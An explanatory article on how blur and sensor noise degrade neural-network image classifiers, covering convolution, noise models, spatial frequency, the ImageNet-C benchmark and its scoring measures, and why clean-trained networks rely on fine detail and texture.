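# How blur and noise affect neural networks, and whether the properties of single neurons matter

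## What do blur and sensor noise do to an image, and what does robustness to them mean?

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "toaster". Most modern classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled photographs, nearly all of them sharp and well lit. Everyday pictures are often worse, for instance when a camera shakes on a moving car or a phone has little light at night. Networks lose a good deal of accuracy on such pictures, while people mostly cope. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) point out in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* that blur, snow and pixelation do not confuse people the way they confuse networks. Blur and noise are both distortions, which are changes to an image that do not depend on the network that will process it.

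### How a classifier works

A greyscale picture is a grid of numbers, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour picture has three such grids. A convolutional neural network, the kind used in most research on blur and noise, passes these numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer holds many filters, which are small grids of weights. The network slides a filter across the picture, and at every position multiplies the pixels underneath by the weights and adds up the products. A filter with only two weights, −1 and +1, side by side, subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, so it gives zero where brightness is even and a large number where dark meets bright.

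The network then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The resulting map shows where the filter's pattern occurs in the picture. Researchers usually treat the filter and its map as one artificial neuron, or unit, and use the map's average as the unit's response (its activation) to that picture.

The second layer runs its filters over the maps from the first, the third over the maps from the second, and so on, so later units can respond to more complicated features. *CNN Explainer* (2020) gives edges as a typical feature for an early layer and car headlights for a late one. In the standard design that *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes, some layers also shrink their maps by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and the last few layers connect every unit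 to every unit in the previous layer.

The final layer produces one score per class. A function called softmax turns the scores v into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and toaster become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the network's answer is "cat".

Training sets the weights. For each labelled picture, the training program computes a loss, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. *Deep Learning* (2018), an introduction for applied mathematicians, describes this loss alongside softmax. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the picture really shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a toaster. The program then works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats this over very many pictures. If the training set contains no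 blurred or noisy pictures, nothing in this procedure favours filters that still work on them.

### Blur

A lens that is out of focus, or a camera that moves while the shutter is open, spreads the light from each point of the scene over several pixels. Each recorded pixel is then a weighted average of its neighbourhood:

blurred(p) = Σ k(p − q) · image(q)

where the sum runs over all pixels q. The grid of weights k is the kernel, and the operation is convolution. It is essentially the same multiply-and-add that a network's filters perform, except that a blur kernel has no negative weights and its weights add up to one, so the overall brightness stays as it was.

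The kernel's shape depends on what causes the blur. Gaussian blur, the usual general-purpose choice, has weights proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²), where r is the distance from the centre and σ sets the width. The kernel for defocus is a flat disc, with weight 1/(πR²) at every pixel within radius R and zero outside. The kernel for motion blur is a line of length L along the direction of movement, with weight 1/L at each point.

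The effect is easy to see in a row of eight pixels that crosses a vertical edge, dark on the left and bright on the right.

| Blur | Weights across the row | Pixel values |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 100 100 100 100 200 200 200 200 |
| Gaussian (coarse) | ¼, ½, ¼ | 100 100 100 125 175 200 200 200 |
| Defocus, disc of five pixels | ⅕, ⅗, ⅕ | 100 100 100 120 180 200 200 200 |
| Sideways motion, three pixels | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 100 100 100 133 167 200 200 200 |

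(The smallest disc is a pixel plus its four nearest neighbours, each with weight ⅕. Three of the five lie in the central column, hence the ⅗.)

In all three cases, the sudden step of 100 has become a ramp. The two-weight edge filter, which gave a single response of 100 on the sharp row, gives 25, 50 and 25 on the Gaussian one. The effect of motion blur depends on its direction, so if the camera had moved up and down, along the edge, this row would not have changed.

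Using one kernel for the whole picture is a simplification. *Neighborhood operations and convolution*, a chapter of a draft textbook from MIT CSAIL, notes that defocus varies with each object's distance and that camera shake, which is mostly rotation, blurs the corners more than the centre. The kernel is nearly constant within a small patch, so the formula still holds there.

### Sensor noise

Light arrives as separate photons at random moments. If a pixel should collect λ photons on average during an exposure, the number n that it actually collects follows a Poisson distribution:

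P(n) = λⁿ e^(−λ) / n!

The variance of this distribution is λ, so its standard deviation is √λ. The scatter around the average is called shot noise. MIT CSAIL's textbook explains that shot noise is a property of light and would be there even with perfect electronics.

Shot noise is larger in bright areas in absolute terms, but it does more harm in dim ones because the signal-to-noise ratio, λ/√λ = √λ, falls as the light falls. The online microscopy textbook bioimagebook gives an example with two pixels, one twice as bright as the other. At 100 and 200 photons, about two thirds of measurements land in the ranges 90–110 and 186–214. At 4 and 8 photons, the corresponding ranges are 2–6 and 5–11, which overlap. The difference between the pixels is 100/√(100 + 200), or 5.8, times its standard deviation in the brighter light, but only 4/√(4 + 8), or 1.2, times with a twenty-fifth of the light.

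Read-out noise comes afterwards, when the chip converts the collected charge into a voltage and then a number. The usual model adds a random value from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and the same standard deviation σ for every pixel, however bright. Both kinds of noise are therefore largest, relative to the signal, in the dark parts of an image. If σ is 3 photons, the total standard deviation on a 100-photon pixel rises only from 10 to 10.4, because variances add, but on a 4-photon pixel it rises from 2 to 3.6.

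Impulse noise replaces individual pixels, typically with black or white, and leaves the rest unchanged. Hendrycks and Dietterich mention bit errors as a cause.

Here is the same row again under each kind of noise. Every line is one possible outcome, and another exposure would give different numbers.

| Noise | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| None | 100 100 100 100 200 200 200 200 |
| Shot noise, good light | 93 108 101 88 211 190 204 183 |
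| Shot noise, 1/25 of the light | 125 50 100 150 175 250 125 200 |
| Read-out noise, σ = 10 | 107 88 103 95 214 192 199 209 |
| Impulse noise | 100 100 0 100 200 200 255 200 |

In the dim row the pixels collected 5, 2, 4, 6, 7, 10, 5 and 8 photons, and the camera multiplied the counts by 25 to restore the brightness. The seventh pixel, on the bright side, is now darker than the fourth, on the dark side. After the ReLU, the edge filter gives 0, 50, 50, 25, 75, 0 and 75 along this row. The real edge produces the 25, and four false edges produce stronger responses. The unit's average response is nearly three times what it was on the clean row, whereas blur flattened the peak without changing the average.

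ImageNet-C, the field's main benchmark of distorted photographs, includes harsher noise than this. Its code, which the software library YAMLE reproduces, computes shot noise on full-size images as if a pure white pixel had collected 60 photons at the mildest of five severities and 3 at the harshest. A pure white pixel in the table's dim row would have collected about 10, which falls between the third and fourth severities. The benchmark's Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 8% to 38% of the full brightness range, compared with 4% in the table.

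A real photograph undergoes several of these in a fixed order. *Image Restoration with Signal-dependent Camera Noise* (2012) combines them in one model. The lens blurs the scene, the sensor records a Poisson-distributed count whose mean is the blurred value, the electronics add Gaussian noise, and the camera rounds the result to a whole number. Because the noise is added after the blur, the blur softens the scene but not the noise.

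The Gaussian is the least accurate part of that model. Measurements in *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020) showed that read-out noise has longer tails than a Gaussian, so large errors occur more often. The Gaussian is still a common approximation, and *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) lists it alongside banding noise, which is the same for every pixel in a row. Robustness benchmarks are even simpler and mostly apply one distortion at a time to finished photographs.

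### Spatial frequency

Any image can also be described as a sum of waves of brightness, which makes blur and noise easier to compare. The waves range from slow ones that stretch across the whole frame to rapid ones that alternate from one pixel to the next. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of cycles it completes per unit of distance. Broad shapes are mostly low frequency, while fine texture and sharp edges need high frequencies. The Fourier transform computes the strength of each wave, and the square of that strength is the wave's power.

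Blur multiplies each wave in an image by a factor. For a Gaussian blur, the factor shrinks steadily as frequency rises. For the kernel ¼, ½, ¼, the factor is ½ + ½ cos(2πf), with f in cycles per pixel, so a wave that repeats every 16 pixels keeps 96% of its strength. The same kernel turns a row that alternates 100, 200, 100, 200 into 150, 150, 150, 150, and no later processing can recover the pattern from those numbers.

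Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel and equally strong everywhere, such as Gaussian noise, is called white noise because on average it adds the same power at every frequency. The power in natural images instead falls off roughly as 1/k², where k is the spatial frequency. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) uses this pattern as its benchmark for natural statistics. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) recounts how the physicist Daniel Ruderman reduced a set of greyscale photographs to pure black and white and found the exponent almost unchanged.

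If image power is proportional to 1/k² and noise power is a constant σ², the signal-to-noise ratio at frequency k is proportional to 1/(σ²k²). Doubling the frequency cuts the ratio to a quarter, and a tenfold increase cuts it to a hundredth. Noise that barely affects the outline of a dog can therefore hide the texture of its fur. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2024) measured this ratio directly in *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition*, with the energy of each distortion fixed at 10% of the energy of the image. The ratio fell with frequency for white noise, Poisson noise, salt-and-pepper noise and Gaussian blur.

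Blur removes fine detail and noise obscures it, but both leave broad shapes in better condition. Some other distortions affect the broad shapes more. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) averaged the changes that different distortions make to small photographs, and found that fog and loss of contrast acted mainly on low frequencies.

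### Average-case and worst-case robustness

"Robustness" has two meanings in this literature, and a network can be robust in one sense but not the other. Here, f(x) is the label the network gives to image x, and y is the correct label.

Average-case robustness is the probability that a network f classifies a distorted image correctly, f(c(x)) = y, averaged over images x and over a set of distortions c chosen without regard to the network. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, correctly classifies 76.1% of clean test images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its accuracy falls to about 29% under Gaussian noise and about 38% under defocus blur, averaged over five levels of severity, as calculated from figures that Hendrycks and Dietterich report.

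Worst-case robustness is the probability that f(x + δ) = y for every change δ up to some small size. An adversary who knows the network chooses δ. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises it.

A simple example shows why adversarial changes are so much more dangerous than noise. Suppose a network's score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, with all weights of size a and mixed signs. If every pixel moves up or down by ε at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by about √10,000 · εa = 100εa. If an adversary picks the directions, the effects all add up and the score shifts by 10,000εa. This shift is a hundred times larger, even though no pixel has changed by more than before. Over small changes, real networks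 behave enough like weighted sums for the method to work.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, tested networks on distorted images and on images with adversarial changes of up to 16 of the 255 brightness levels. They also varied how strongly each unit favoured a single class over the rest, which is called its selectivity. Networks with less selective units did better on the distorted images and worse on the adversarial ones.

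This raises the questions of why networks that do well on clean photographs fail so badly when fine detail disappears or noise covers it, and whether the number of classes a single unit responds to affects how badly the network fails.

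## How is robustness to blur and noise measured?

Most measurements of robustness to blur and noise use ImageNet-C or a smaller copy of it. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by using a program to apply 15 types of distortion, each at five severities, to the 50,000 photographs on which researchers usually test ImageNet classifiers.

| Group | Types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
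| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Zoom blur imitates a camera moving quickly towards an object. Frosted-glass blur shuffles neighbouring pixels at random, so in some respects it behaves more like noise. Where possible, the program varies each distortion from image to image, for example by generating a different fog cloud each time.

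Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on any of the 15 types of distortion used in the test, and ask researchers who do so to say it clearly. People handle unfamiliar distortions well, such as a new photo filter, and the benchmark is meant to test networks for the same ability. Training on other distortions is fine, and four spare types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation) are available for tuning a method. Researchers can easily break the rule by accident. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, report that they trained small networks with AutoAugment, a popular recipe for altering training images, before they learned that its standard settings include changes of brightness and contrast.

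CIFAR-10-C applies the same types and severities of corruption to the test images of CIFAR-10, which are 32 pixels wide and fall into 10 classes. Tiny ImageNet-C does the same for Tiny ImageNet, whose images are 64 pixels wide and fall into 200 classes. Training a network on such small images takes little compute, so these datasets suit experiments that need dozens of networks. Random guessing is correct 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet and 0.1% on ImageNet.

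### From error rates to a score

The plainest summary is distorted accuracy, averaged over types and severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to allow for the fact that some distortions are harder than others, so they divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. If E(f, s, c) is the percentage of images that network f gets wrong under distortion c at severity s, the corruption error is

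CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)

where the sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 CEs, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

A network that makes few errors on clean images starts with an advantage here. Relative CE removes it by counting only the errors that the distortion adds:

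Relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f, s, c) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, s, c) − E(AlexNet, clean)]

For example, AlexNet misclassifies 43.5% of clean images and 88.6% of images with Gaussian noise, while ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% and 70.9%. ResNet-50's CE is 70.9/88.6, or 80%, and its relative CE is (70.9 − 23.9)/(88.6 − 43.5) = 47.0/45.1, or 104%. ResNet-50 makes a fifth fewer errors than AlexNet on noisy images, but noise increases its error rate by slightly more.

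Dividing by AlexNet's results awkwardly gives more weight to corruptions that affect AlexNet less. AlexNet loses 48.8 points of accuracy to impulse noise but only 13.0 to changes of brightness, so an extra point of error under brightness changes raises the relative score almost four times as much as one under impulse noise. SqueezeNet, a compact network, has a relative CE of 229 for JPEG compression, and this one corruption raises its average from 110 to 118.

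Small differences between papers' results also call for caution. Fischer and Alemi note that research groups use slightly different versions of the distorted images. The official ones are lightly compressed JPEG files, so every "Gaussian noise" image is also slightly distorted by compression. Some groups distort the images in memory and skip the compression, which can change the results, especially for noise.

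### Three measures, three verdicts

Suppose network A classifies 60% of clean images correctly and network B 90%. The table gives hypothetical accuracies for both networks under three distortions. The ratio is distorted accuracy divided by clean accuracy, and the drop is clean accuracy minus distorted accuracy, in percentage points.

| Distortion | Network A | Network B | Higher accuracy | Higher ratio | Smaller drop |
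|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 50% (ratio 0.83, drop 10) | 70% (ratio 0.78, drop 20) | B | A | A |
| Moderate | 30% (ratio 0.50, drop 30) | 50% (ratio 0.56, drop 40) | B | B | A |
| Harsh | 5% (ratio 0.08, drop 55) | 15% (ratio 0.17, drop 75) | B | B | A |

B always has higher raw accuracy, but its accuracy also always drops more than A's. Which model has the better ratio depends on whether the distortion is mild or moderate.

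The last row shows a floor effect. Network A started with 60 points, so it cannot lose more than that. Under the harsh distortion it gets nearly everything wrong, but its drop is 20 points smaller than B's. A network close to chance looks robust by this measure because its accuracy cannot fall much further.

The ratio also has a floor problem when there are few classes. On CIFAR-10, a network reduced to guessing still scores 10%. Its ratio is 0.20 if its clean accuracy was 50% and 0.11 if it was 95%, even though in both cases it can no longer recognise anything. Subtracting chance accuracy from both the clean and corrupted accuracies before dividing removes the problem. In experiments that alter a network's units, the result can depend on the choice of measure, because altering the units may also lower clean accuracy.

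The best-known finding from ImageNet-C also depends on which measure is used. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich compared AlexNet with later networks. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, but the relative mCE rose from 100 to 105.0, and for some networks in between it was above 120. They concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that the newer networks did better on distorted images mostly because they did better on all images.

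The other measures can be calculated from their published figures. Averaged over the 15 types of distortion, accuracy on distorted images is 21% for AlexNet and 39% for ResNet-50. The drops are almost equal, at 35 and 37 points, but the ratios are 0.37 and 0.51. So the stagnation is real if robustness means losing fewer points, but ResNet-50 keeps a much larger share of its accuracy. AlexNet's drop is also smaller partly because its accuracy was near the floor for some distortions, such as 7.7% under impulse noise, and had little room to fall further. The finding is now out of date, and even in the same paper a larger network, ResNeXt-101, had a relative mCE of 80.1.

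Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed asking how a network compares with ordinary networks of the same clean accuracy. They plotted clean against shifted accuracy for 78 networks trained without any special robustness method and fitted a trend, β. The effective robustness of a network f is its distance above that trend:

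ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(clean accuracy of f)

If ordinary networks with 90% clean accuracy usually reach 45% under the moderate distortion above, network B's 50% gives it an effective robustness of 5 points. This is probably the fairest of the measures, but it requires many ordinary networks to estimate the trend.

A network's distance above the trend can mislead on its own, because a training method may increase it while making the network less accurate on every test. Taori and colleagues found an example using a test that scored each network by its worst answer across neighbouring video frames. Networks trained on adversarial images were 6.7 points above the trend on average, but the ResNet-50s among them were 8.5 points less accurate on the test than ResNet-50s without that training. A useful method should improve both accuracy on the test and distance above the trend.

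### Distortions that duplicate one another

Seven of the 15 types are noises or blurs, and a network that is robust to one of these is often robust to others. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) trained copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, to sort photographs into five broad classes such as dogs and fish. They trained each copy on one kind of distortion. Without such training, the network's ratio under salt-and-pepper noise was 0.79. Training on Gaussian noise raised it to 0.98, almost as high as the 0.99 reached by training on salt-and-pepper noise itself. The task was easy because it had only five classes, so the transfer may look more complete than it would on ImageNet.

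Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, turned this comparison into a number. For distortions c₁ and c₂, they train network m₁ on the first, m₂ on the second and m₀ on clean images only. If R(m, c) is the ratio of network m under distortion c, the overlapping score is

O = max{0, ½ [ (R(m₁, c₂) − R(m₀, c₂)) / (R(m₂, c₂) − R(m₀, c₂)) + (R(m₂, c₁) − R(m₀, c₁)) / (R(m₁, c₁) − R(m₀, c₁)) ]}

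Each fraction measures how much of the benefit of training on one distortion a network can get by training on the other instead. For example, in the 2019 figures for defocus and motion blur, training on defocus raised the ratio under motion blur from 0.74 to 0.94, and training on motion blur itself raised it to 0.99, so the fraction is 0.20/0.25 = 0.80. In the other direction, it is 0.29/0.37 = 0.78. The score is the average of the two fractions, 0.79, where 1 means complete overlap.

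Within ImageNet-C, the noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped substantially. All of them damage fine detail, so the benchmark effectively counts resistance to that damage many times. Laugros and colleagues then looked at four training methods known for good ImageNet-C results. The methods lowered the average CE by 10 to 22 points on the noises, blurs and pixelation, but by only 5 to 10 on the other seven types. Two further distortions, a plain border around the picture and a plain square covering part of it, overlapped with nothing in ImageNet-C, and three of the four methods made ResNet-50 worse on both.

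The imbalance does little harm in a study of blur and noise, but mCE still obscures differences between types of corruption. ResNet-50's average CE is about 82 for the noises and 81 for the blurs, against 69 for the weather group, so its overall score of 76.7 doesn't show that it improved on AlexNet least for blur and noise. Blur and noise are also worth reporting separately from each other. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) sorted 40 distortions into six groups by their overlaps, and the blurs had a group to themselves. Across 21 networks, robustness to two distortions from the same group had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for two distortions from different groups.

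### Training images that resemble the test

A training set that leaves out the 15 test distortions can still contain distortions that look like them. For example, overlaying several copies of a picture, each shifted sideways by a different amount, looks much like motion blur. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) investigated how much of the progress on ImageNet-C came from such similarities in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*.

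One study measured how closely a training recipe resembles a test distortion. It fed clean and altered images to a trained network, recorded the responses of the last hidden layer, and used the average change in those responses to represent each alteration. The distance between a recipe and a distortion is the distance from the distortion's average change to the nearest one in a large sample of the recipe's alterations. The study used the nearest rather than the average of the sample because a few similar training examples are enough for a network to learn to handle a distortion. When networks were trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

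Researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine simple alterations, such as shifting the image or inverting its bright pixels. For 12 of the 15 distortions, the rank correlation between a combination's distance from the distortion and the network's error on it was above 0.6, so training with combinations closer to a distortion generally led to fewer errors on it.

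Mintun and colleagues then built ImageNet-C-bar. They chose the 10 of 30 new distortions that were least like those in ImageNet-C, and set the severities so that an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 would make about as many errors on both benchmarks. The table gives ResNet-50's error rates after several kinds of training. Patch Gaussian adds squares of noise to training images, AugMix blends differently altered copies of an image, and DeepAugment passes images through a second network whose internal computations it deliberately disrupts.

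| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain over ordinary training, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1, then 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8, then 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9, then 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1, then 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of its advantage, while AugMix and DeepAugment keep more than half of theirs. Five networks that do not rely mainly on altered training images showed no consistent decline, so the new benchmark is probably not just harder. The choice of distortions still matters a great deal. Without two of the ten, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have matched ordinary training.

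It can make sense to train a network on blur or noise similar to what it will be tested on. A network for a noisy camera, for example, should be trained on noise. But its test score then measures how well it learned that noise, and is poor evidence of how it would handle distortions it has never seen. The same problem arises with networks trained on web-scale collections, which already contain many distorted pictures. A newer benchmark, LAION-C, was designed to take this into account.

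### Tests with real cameras

ImageNet-C's distortions are all computer-generated, and people disagree about how well they represent real ones. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 networks and found that robustness to synthetic changes was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. However, their natural changes were mostly newly collected photographs, unusual viewpoints, differences between video frames and the like, so they tested whether robustness to blur and noise carries over to other problems, rather than the narrower question of whether robustness to synthetic blur predicts robustness to real blur.

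Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) tested that directly in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They collected a dataset called Real Blurry Images, with 1,000 photographs in 100 ImageNet classes, by searching the photo site Flickr for class names together with the word "blurry".

| Network | Error on ImageNet-C's four blurs | Error on Real Blurry Images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65% | 58.7% |
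| with training on speckle noise | 62% | 56.9% |
| with AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| with DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |
| with adversarial training | 74% | 71.6% |

The methods rank similarly in both columns, which Hendrycks and colleagues took as strong support for synthetic tests. But the best method reduces error by 20 points on synthetic blur and by only 7 on real blur. With 1,000 photographs, an error rate near 55% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the gap between AugMix and DeepAugment could easily be due to chance. Because the photographs have no sharp versions for comparison, nobody can calculate how much the blur itself reduced accuracy.

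Part of the discrepancy may come from the shape of the blur. Simulations represent defocus as a disc, but real lenses rarely produce one. *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (2023) used blur kernels derived from lens optics, which vary in shape and differ between colours, and matched them to discs of comparable strength. Networks differed in how well they handled these kernels, so testing with a disc alone is incomplete.

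ImageNet-ES provides the most controlled evidence on noise and exposure. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 pictures from Tiny ImageNet on a screen in a dark room and took 202,000 photographs of them. They switched the ceiling lamps on and off and varied the camera's shutter speed, aperture and ISO (its sensitivity to light, which brings noise when set high). An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 86.3% of the original pictures correctly. On the photographs, its accuracy averaged 50.2% across the manual settings and was 80.1% at the best ones. With automatic exposure, which manufacturers tune for human viewers, it was 32.2%.

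Baek and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet-50 in several ways. Adding AugMix, DeepAugment and some simpler alterations raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.0% to 57.4% but barely changed it on the real photographs of ImageNet-ES (49.1%, compared with 49.6%). Training partly on real photographs from the same studio raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES to 55.8% but barely changed it on ImageNet-C (51.8%).

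This looks damaging for ImageNet-C, but it is not decisive, since the fine-tuning used a small set of pictures.

In a second comparison, a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 61.4% on the manual settings, against 50.2% for the ordinary ResNet-50. The paper lists the first network as pretrained on a larger collection of images, so the difference may come from the extra data. The gain from studio photographs is open to Mintun and colleagues' objection, because the training and test pictures came from the same camera and the same room.

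A screen is also an unusual subject because it emits light. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) made a second set, ImageNet-ES Diverse, in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*. It has 192,000 photographs of objects that don't emit light, taken under six kinds of lighting. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the objects are printed pictures. Prints and screens are both flat and motionless, so a slow shutter should cause little motion blur and a wide aperture little defocus. Both sets mainly test exposure and noise. The 1,000 photographs from Flickr remain the closest of these checks to a test of real blur.

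## Why does a network trained on clean images fail on blurred and noisy ones?

Systematic measurements began with *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (Dodge and Karam, 2016), which tested four ImageNet classifiers on 10,000 photographs with increasing amounts of blur, noise, compression and lost contrast. All four stayed fairly accurate under compression and low contrast but quickly lost accuracy under blur and noise. When the noise had a standard deviation of 90 brightness levels out of 255, average accuracy was below 20%, although people could still easily recognise the objects.

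Dodge and Karam also compared the maps inside one of the networks, the 16-layer VGG-16, for clean and distorted versions of a Persian cat picture. Blur barely changed the first layer's maps but changed those of the last convolutional layer a lot. Noise disturbed many of the first layer's filters directly and also changed the last layer's maps a lot. A comparison using one picture is weak evidence that small changes grow as they pass through a network, but *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that units with stable responses also become scarcer in the deeper layers of ResNet-18.

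*Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich, 2016) measured how blur affects top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right label is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. VGG-16 scored 90.9% on sharp images, 81.5% on images blurred with a defocus disc 4 pixels in radius, and 61.0% when the radius was 8 pixels. The blurred images were 384 pixels on their shorter side.

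A network does well on the kind of image it was trained on, and even badly blurred images contain most of the information it needs. Vasiljevic and colleagues trained VGG-16 for three more passes through the training set, on a mixture of sharp and defocused images. Accuracy at blur radius 8 rose to 87.0%, while accuracy on sharp images hardly changed (90.6%). Another copy, trained further on radius-8 blur alone, reached 88.4% at that blur but only 16.1% on sharp images, so sharp images are not easier in themselves.

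Noise may be harder to learn. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with fairly strong Gaussian noise. It classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of new images with the same noise. An ordinary network classifies about 95% of new clean images correctly.

Researchers have attributed the failure of clean-trained networks on distorted images to their reliance on fine detail, to class boundaries that lie close to ordinary images, and to a mismatch between distorted images and the statistics the networks stored during training.

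### Reliance on fine detail

A network tends to learn any pattern that predicts the labels, including patterns that people hardly notice. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures containing only high frequencies. The pictures looked almost blank to people, but the networks classified more than half of them correctly. This fine detail helps a network classify clean photographs, but blur removes it and noise masks it.

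Yin and colleagues mapped how sensitive a network is to different frequencies. They added a single wave of brightness, of fixed strength, to each test image and recorded the network's error rate, then repeated this for every combination of horizontal and vertical frequency. A normally trained network made many errors for all but the lowest-frequency waves. On ImageNet, one added wave could reduce accuracy to below 30%.

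After training on images with Gaussian noise, the map showed much lower error rates at high frequencies but slightly higher ones at the lowest. The table gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, two of which have a fixed filter in front. The low-pass filter keeps roughly the lower half of the frequencies in each direction, and the high-pass filter removes only the very lowest frequencies.

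| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with Gaussian noise | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 94% | 92% | 94% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 74% | 54% |
| Gaussian blur | 73% | 79% | 89% | 65% |
| Defocus blur | 85% | 84% | 91% | 75% |
| Motion blur | 81% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 82% | 88% |
| Low contrast | 82% | 57% | 69% | 78% |

Training with noise greatly improved accuracy under shot noise but greatly reduced it in fog and low contrast. Fog and low contrast act mainly on low frequencies, which a network relies on mostly once it has learned to ignore fine detail. The low-pass network tests this explanation because it cannot use fine detail at all. It too did better than the ordinary network under noise and worse in fog and low contrast. On ImageNet, the high-pass filter had the opposite effect, raising accuracy in fog from 57%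 to 65% and lowering it under Gaussian noise from 45% to 40%.

The results for blur fit this explanation less well. The low-pass filter improved accuracy under all three blurs in the table, as expected, since blur then removes little that the network was using. Training with noise improved accuracy under Gaussian blur but slightly reduced it under motion blur. Learning to cope with noise evidently differs from learning to do without fine detail. A noise-trained network may still depend on strong edges, which stand out from noise but lose sharpness under blur.

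An experiment by Vasiljevic and colleagues supports the idea that blur hurts accuracy by removing fine detail. They gave VGG-16 the same photographs at twice the size. The larger photographs contain at least as much information, but each blurred edge covers twice as many pixels, while the network's filters stay the same size. Accuracy at a blur radius of 8 fell from 61.0% to 22.5%, while accuracy on sharp images stayed at about 91%.

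Frequency alone can't explain these failures, though. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", which is random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. This lowered accuracy in the thickest fog from 74% to 46%, even though the network became less sensitive to single low-frequency waves. If only frequency mattered, the training should have helped. Fog noise matches the average strength of fog's waves but not how they line up, and in real fog they line up to form smooth clouds. Yin and colleagues also point out that natural images have most of their power at low frequencies, so a network can more easily learn to ignore high frequencies than low ones.

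Neural networks differ in which frequencies they are most sensitive to. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) calculated how strongly a network's output responds to small changes at each frequency. They found that the frequencies with the strongest response depended on the dataset, the training method and the network's design.

### Texture and shape

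Dodge and Karam suggested in 2016 that blur might harm networks by removing textures, such as fur. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested how much networks depend on texture. They made pictures whose shape and texture belonged to different classes, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time and ResNet-50 22%.

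A network can reach fairly high accuracy on ImageNet using texture alone. Geirhos and colleagues tested a version of ResNet-50 that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how the patches fitted together. Its top-5 accuracy was 70%, compared with 93% for the normal version.

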